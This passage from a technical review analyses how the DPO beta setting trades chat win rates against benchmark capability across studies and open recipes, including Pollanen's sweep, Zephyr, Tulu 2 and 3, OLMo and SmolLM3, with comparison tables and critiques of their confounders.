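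|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.25 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | 5.12 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | 3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | 3.83 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | 3.66 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 3.67 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | 3.17 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | 2.02 |

The logic score was positive at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at the other ten. Pollanen interprets this as a narrow positive range with sharp edges. The other two models showed no such range. Llama's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen's changed smoothly.

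The evidence for sharp edges is weak. Five seeds at β = 0.006 gave logic scores with a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. The scores from β = 0.008 to β = 0.020 all lie between −0.06 and 0.16, so a different seed could reorder them. Pollanen reports that signs flip between seeds. A broad hump around 0.01 is more believable because the scores at both ends are about 0.4 lower.

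The logic score averages three questions, so zero has no special meaning here either. At β = 0.01, the model preferred the right answer on one question by a wide margin (2.38) and the wrong answer on the other two (−0.62 and −1.62). The average was 0.04, which on its own could suggest that the model had just learned to reason.

A second experiment in the same paper shows how unreliable single runs are. Pollanen trained Mistral with five seeds at β = 0.01 and found an average score of −0.75 on resistance to false claims. The single run at the same beta in the main sweep had scored 1.25.

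That second experiment tests whether the order of betas matters. One group of runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The second group scored lower on logic (−0.12 versus 0.29), and Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high beta does lasting damage. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and extra training at low beta can do harm by itself. A fair control would have trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01. Qu and colleagues saw little lasting damage to chat scores in adaptive runs that began at β = 0.80, but they published no benchmark scores for those runs.

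Pollanen also found that GSM8K accuracy for Mistral peaked at β = 0.02, and presented this as a benchmark improving while reasoning decays. Pollanen describes the logic score at that point as strongly negative, but the table gives −0.02, which is effectively zero. The GSM8K peak may still be real. If so, the best beta for mathematics can be somewhat above the value that maximises chat scores, but the study has no chat scores to check this.

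For Llama 2, the logic score fell as the DPO preference margin rose, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 betas. This agrees with Najafi and Fyshe's result for their 1B model, that success on preference pairs is a bad way to select a model. But the logic score, which Pollanen elsewhere calls frozen, changed only slightly, so the correlation is a poor measure of how much capability was at risk.

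The training setup is also far from common practice. The models had no SFT before DPO, and each LoRA run lasted 200 steps with batches of four pairs. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the order of the pairs may largely determine the outcome of such a short run. Pollanen gives good grounds for repeating runs with several seeds and looking at individual tasks, but the study is weak evidence for a sharp drop near β = 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

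### The results side by side

Each row compares weak with strong anchoring as closely as the study allows.

| Study | Betas | Chat change | Capability change | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Najafi and Fyshe | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 | Choosing by win rate adds 14.7 points (360M), 4.9 (1B) or 0.5 (8B) | The same choice costs 1.6, 3.9 or 1.8 points on multiple-choice tests | Epochs vary along with beta; high learning rates; LoRA on 1B and 8B |
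| Qu and colleagues | 0.01 against the SFT model | Length-controlled win rate up 12.4 points (Llama) and 8.7 (Qwen) | Average up 3.5 and 1.5 points; GSM8K up 5.8 and 2.3 | No benchmark scores at other fixed betas; no code tests |
| *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* | 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.01, length-controlled up 6.4 points, raw down 1.9 | GSM8K and MMLU flat; TruthfulQA up 3.8; IFEval down 2.2 | Modified loss; one run per beta; starting model already tuned for chat |
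| Leng and colleagues | 2 to 15, length-normalised | Not measured | From 15 to 2, mathematics up 8.6 points (Olmo) and 1.2 (Gemma); Gemma follows instructions less well | Beta also sets the weight of the preferences against the likelihood term |
| Pollanen | 0.0005 to 0.1 | Not measured | Mistral's logic score highest around 0.01, GSM8K at 0.02 | 14 hand-made probes; no SFT; 200-step LoRA runs; large differences between seeds |

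## How Zephyr, Tulu and later open recipes set beta

Several developers have taken their beta from an earlier recipe. Hugging Face reported β = 0.1 for Zephyr in 2023, and Ai2 copied that value for Tulu 2. A year later, Ai2 compared several betas for Tulu 3 and found that low ones seriously harmed the model in long training runs. Hugging Face found something similar with SmolLM3 in 2025. Neither developer published separate chat scores for each beta, so both comparisons mostly concern capability.

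### Zephyr: one beta, several training lengths

Zephyr-7B is a chat model that Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each of its 64,000 prompts, they chose the answer that GPT-4 had rated highest and rejected one of the other three at random. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs easier to tell apart, and Wu and colleagues found that such pairs tend to favour a higher beta.

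They set β to 0.1, the peak learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the batch size to 32. The paper explains what beta does but reports no results for any other value. Tunstall and colleagues did vary the length of training:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1, raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

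The first epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2. The next two epochs added 4.5 points. After one epoch, the model already ranked its training pairs perfectly, which normally signals overfitting, yet its chat scores kept rising. When SFT had lasted more than one epoch, however, longer DPO training lowered the scores.

Longer training and a lower beta both let the margins grow, so one can partly substitute for the other. Zephyr was trained for three epochs, or about 6,000 updates. That is at least twelve times as many as in the runs by Qu and colleagues, though with smaller batches. The longer training may be why Zephyr improved noticeably at β = 0.1, where Qu and colleagues saw only a small gain.

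Zephyr's benchmark scores aren't enough to tell whether DPO reduced its capability. Tunstall and colleagues report 61.44 on MMLU, 62.03 on ARC, 84.52 on HellaSwag and 57.44 on TruthfulQA, and conclude that DPO improves academic performance. But their table compares Zephyr with other developers' models and omits the SFT model that Zephyr was trained from. Mistral-Instruct, which has the same base model, scored 55.38 on MMLU, but it was also fine-tuned on different data.

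All four tests are also multiple-choice, so they could miss a loss in written mathematics like the one Meng and colleagues found with a similar pipeline on Mistral 7B. Tunstall and colleagues note that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models in the mathematics and coding parts of MT-Bench, but that comparison doesn't show whether DPO caused the gap.

### Three betas under one name

Hugging Face's public training recipe for Zephyr-7B uses a different beta from the paper. In *Question*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face's site, a user called eengad asked whether a small Gemma-based version of Zephyr had used β = 0.1. The person who replied gave 0.01 and linked to the Zephyr-7B configuration file in Hugging Face's alignment handbook, calling it the "original recipe". They also mentioned, less confidently, a default of 0.05 in a newer recipe, probably the one for Hugging Face's own Gemma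 version of Zephyr.

Nobody in the thread gives a reason for either value. Its only scores are from MT-Bench, where the Gemma model scored 4.22 after SFT and 4.35 after DPO with β = 0.01, a gain too small to distinguish from noise. A user's code on a DeepLearning.AI forum, *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, also uses β = 0.01. That code trains a version with LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the paper's.

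A later paper that says it follows "the Zephyr recipe" could therefore be using a beta of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. In the five-run sweep by Qu and colleagues, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 more than doubled the length-controlled win rate. Anyone reproducing a Zephyr result needs that model's configuration file as well as the paper.

### Tulu 2: the same settings at three sizes

DPO appeared in May 2023, but researchers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked well, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, which credits Zephyr and Tulu 2 with opening up the field. With so few working examples, copying one was a sensible way to start.

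Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, did that for Tulu 2, a set of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took β = 0.1, the learning rate, the batch size, the three epochs and the UltraFeedback data from Zephyr. They were surprised that the same settings worked at all three sizes, and they stressed that DPO needed the low learning rate to train stably. They did not report a second beta. Unlike the Zephyr paper, theirs does give scores before and after DPO:

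| Measure | 7B, SFT → DPO | 13B, SFT → DPO | 70B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1, raw win rate (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| Answer length (characters) | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
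| HumanEval | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TyDiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval win rates rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points, while answers grew by 15% to 40%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so the longer answers probably account for some of the gain. Zephyr's answers in the same evaluation were much longer, averaging 2,721 characters, but it won only slightly more often than the 7B Tulu model (86.3% against 85.1%). If both models really used β = 0.1, the difference in length must come from something other than β, most likely the base model and the SFT data.

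Capability held up well on most tests, with the clear exception of TyDiQA, which tests reading comprehension in several languages. Averaged over the five capability tests in the table, the 70B model lost 4.2 points. Without TyDiQA, it lost only about 0.7, and the two smaller models gained slightly. The GSM8K changes look like noise. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, and the standard error for that sample would be about three points.

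Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss on TyDiQA to the mostly English training data, which may have pushed answers in other languages further from what the model was trained on. The scoring may also contribute. TyDiQA compares the words in an answer with those in a short reference answer, so a model loses points if it adds a polite sentence around the right name. Llama 2's chat models also scored low, with the 7B version at 22.7 compared with 51.2 for the base model. Reading a sample of the answers would show how much of the loss came from extra words.

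The MT-Bench averages may also obscure a loss in mathematics and coding, where GPT-4's ratings fell at all three model sizes. The drop was clearest for the 13B model, whose coding score fell from 4.30 to 3.60 and mathematics score from 3.75 to 2.95, while its writing score rose from 7.30 to 8.70. These figures are weak evidence because each category has only ten questions and GPT-4 is an unreliable judge of mathematics. GSM8K and HumanEval show no matching decline.

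The table compares DPO at one beta with no DPO, so it can't show a trade-off across beta. At β = 0.5, the 70B model might have kept most of its TyDiQA score and still gained on AlpacaEval, or it might have changed too little to gain anything. Training for one epoch at β = 0.1 might have preserved the TyDiQA score just as well. Testing these possibilities would take more runs.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the same group compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which β multiplies an explicit KL penalty. They say that tuning this β was important for PPO's performance. On Tulu 2 13B, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across several datasets. Changing DPO's β could plausibly shift its average by more than that, so a fair comparison needs similar tuning for both methods.

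### Tulu 3: longer training made low betas costly

For Tulu 3, Ai2 went back to the settings it had inherited. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several losses and settings. These are the DPO results, all with batches of 32 pairs:

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | – | – | – | 55.7 |
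| Standard | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Four length-normalised runs differ only in beta, so they form a proper beta sweep. The average score drops each time beta is lowered, slowly at first and then sharply, and falls by 8.9 points in total between β = 15 and β = 2. None of the four runs beats the SFT model's average. The β = 15 run matches it exactly, either because little changed or because gains and losses cancelled out.

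Training for fewer epochs helped more than raising beta. From a baseline of β = 5 and three epochs, raising beta to 15 recovered 2.3 points, cutting the learning rate to a fifth recovered 2.7, and stopping after one epoch recovered 3.9. Only the runs with a lower learning rate or a single epoch finished above the SFT model. This suggests that β = 5 was workable but Zephyr's three-epoch schedule was too long for it.

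Ai2's table has no length-normalised one-epoch runs at other values of β, so it doesn't show that β = 5 is best for one epoch. In one-epoch runs, Leng and colleagues got their best Olmo 3 mathematics scores at β = 2, and Qu and colleagues saw no benchmark losses at a standard beta of 0.01, which is roughly a normalised beta of 3 for a 300-token answer. The collapse at β = 2 in Ai2's table may require both a low beta and a long run.

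The table is weak evidence that length-normalised DPO works better than the standard loss. Lambert and colleagues ran standard DPO only once, for three epochs at β = 0.1, and it scored about as well as the normalised loss did on the same schedule at β = 10 or 15. They did not try standard DPO with the shorter schedule or the lower learning rate that made the normalised loss succeed. A one-epoch run with the standard loss might have done just as well.

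### What Tulu 3's average rewards

The average weights twelve scores equally. Ten measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, one measures safety, and one is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Lambert and colleagues don't break down the beta results by test, but they list all twelve scores for a neighbouring experiment, where the average is the plain mean.

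The chat score alone can't explain the drop at β = 2. The average fell by 8.9 points across twelve tests, or about 107 points in total. Models from the neighbouring experiment scored about 20 on AlpacaEval 2, so even a fall to zero on that test would account for less than a fifth of the total. If low beta raised the chat score, as it did for Qu and colleagues, the other eleven scores must have fallen by more than 107 points combined.

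It is unclear whether the model lost knowledge and skill or just stopped answering in the expected form. Lambert and colleagues say elsewhere that many of the lowest scores in their model comparisons come from formatting failures or repetitive output. A model that repeats itself would fail GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. Either problem is a good reason to avoid that beta setting, but only a loss of knowledge and skill would show that weak anchoring erases capability.

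For the final models, Lambert and colleagues chose the normalised loss with β = 5 and one epoch. They also replaced UltraFeedback with a larger set of preference pairs, some of which contained the SFT model's own answers. The 8B model trained on 271,409 pairs in batches of 128, which took about 2,100 updates. The successful one-epoch run on UltraFeedback took a similar number, but with batches a quarter of the size.

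The 70B and 405B models used the same beta. At 70B, Lambert and colleagues tuned the learning rate rather than beta. On the final preference data, lowering it from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4, though the higher rate had been better on an earlier data mix. At 405B, the compute needed for training limited tuning, and they kept the lower rate.

In the released models, one chat test can strongly influence an average. The next table gives the change from SFT to DPO in points. The first and third rows were calculated from the individual test scores. The 405B average covers ten tests because it leaves out TruthfulQA and DROP.

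| Change after DPO | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | +4.1 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| Share of the average gain due to AlpacaEval 2 | 43% | 54% | 89% |
| MMLU | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| GSM8K | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| HumanEval+ | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Safety | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

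AlpacaEval is only one of twelve tests in the average, or one of ten at 405B, but its score changes so much more than the others that it accounts for about half of the average gain in the smaller models and nearly all of it in the largest. A beta that raised the win rate by 24 points and lowered each of the other eleven scores by two points would slightly raise a twelve-test average. Selecting beta by an average that includes a chat test therefore doesn't guarantee that capability is preserved. A developer who wants that guarantee can set a minimum score for each capability test or average the chat and capability scores separately.

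Most capability scores rose at 8B and 70B, which fits the idea that the preference data matter at least as much as beta. But some of the mathematics gain that guided Lambert and colleagues' choices may have been an improvement in formatting. They kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at during development. On one of these, DeepMind Mathematics, the 8B model improved by only 0.7 points after DPO, compared with 10.5 on MATH. They suspect that the models had learned to answer in LaTeX, as MATH expects, and kept using it where it wasn't wanted.

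### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 carried the normalised loss over to its fully open OLMo models. Its training documentation provides scripts for reproducing the DPO stages of Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and 13B, but the documentation itself doesn't give the betas or explain how Ai2 chose them. Ai2 reports that the reproduced models roughly match the originals, with small differences that may come from random seeds.

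Olmo 3 kept β = 5. The closest published test, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, left out β = 2, which did badly in Tulu 3's three-epoch runs.

Ai2's researchers put more of their effort into the preference data. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, present delta learning, which relies more on the difference in quality between two answers than on the quality of the better one. In their example, DPO on pairs from weak models raised a student model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5%. A gain that large leaves less reason to search for a better beta, but it doesn't show that a value chosen on UltraFeedback is still best for the new pairs.

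### SmolLM3: selection without a chat judge

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face that can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the team compared DPO with several related losses and chose APO-zero. For a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, its loss is

$$-\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

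where ρ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The loss rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely than under the reference model and the rejected answer less likely, each on its own terms. DPO looks only at the gap between them, so it can succeed even when both become less likely. Beta multiplies summed log-ratios, as in standard DPO, so its values are on the standard scale.

The team swept beta from 0.01 to 0.99, starting from the finished SFT model. The best value was 0.1, both with and without extended reasoning. Scores for direct answers stayed fairly stable across several betas. A lower beta left the model worse than its SFT version.

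The playbook says that lower betas keep the model closer to the reference, when in fact higher betas do. It therefore takes the sweep as evidence that matching the preference data matters more than staying close to the SFT model. The sweep suggests the opposite, since the models that did worst were the least constrained to stay close to the SFT model. Because of the same mistake, the playbook warns that high betas may erase abilities its tests don't cover, when that risk is greater at low betas.

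Hugging Face recommends trying beta values between 0.01 and 0.5, which is a reasonable range. It also says that values above 0.1 seem preferable, although 0.1 itself scored highest.

The damage at low beta is surprising because SmolLM3's answers are so long. In some of the early SFT data, responses with extended reasoning averaged more than 1,000 tokens. At that length, a standard beta of 0.01 constrains the model as strongly as a normalised beta of 10, which did Tulu 3 almost no damage even after three epochs. The conversion is only approximate here because APO-zero is a different loss. SmolLM3 is also smaller than Tulu 3, and a long chain of reasoning gives it more chances to make an error that makes the answer wrong.

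Other settings showed a similar pattern. Hugging Face tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and chose 10⁻⁶ because higher rates hurt extended reasoning. Direct answers did best at 5 × 10⁻⁶, mainly because of one coding test. The team also tried between 2,000 and 340,000 preference pairs, and extended reasoning got worse beyond 100,000. As with Tulu 3, training too hard or too long could undo gains from SFT, and raising beta was one of several ways to prevent this.

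The tests were quite different from Zephyr's. They covered competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science, instruction following, tool use, several languages and long documents, but did not include AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. The playbook advises giving little weight to crowdsourced human ratings because these tend to favour flattery and flowery language. The sweep is good evidence that β = 0.01 was too low for this model's capabilities, but it can't show whether a lower beta would have won more chat comparisons.

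The preference for higher betas in Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 is compatible with the chat results from Qu and colleagues, who found the highest win rate at 0.01. Qu and colleagues trained for one short epoch and selected by chat score, while Ai2's sweep used three epochs and mostly capability tests, and Hugging Face left out chat judges. These differences in training length and selection criterion could explain much of the difference in preferred beta.

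| Recipe | Loss | β | DPO epochs | How the developer chose | Published evidence on beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, paper | Standard DPO | 0.1 | 3 | Chat scores guided the number of epochs; no reason given for beta | One value |
| Zephyr, public configuration | Standard DPO | 0.01 | – | No reason given in the thread | None in the thread |
| Tulu 2 | Standard DPO | 0.1 | 3 | Copied from Zephyr | One value, with scores before and after DPO |
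| Tulu 3 | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | Average of twelve scores, including AlpacaEval 2 | Four values at three epochs, but only β = 5 at one epoch |
| Olmo 3 | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | – | Apparently carried over from Tulu 3 | Comparison of 5 and 10 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* |
| SmolLM3 | APO-zero | 0.1 (best in sweep) | 1 in the comparison of losses | Capability and instruction-following tests, with no AlpacaEval or MT-Bench | Sweep from 0.01 to 0.99 |
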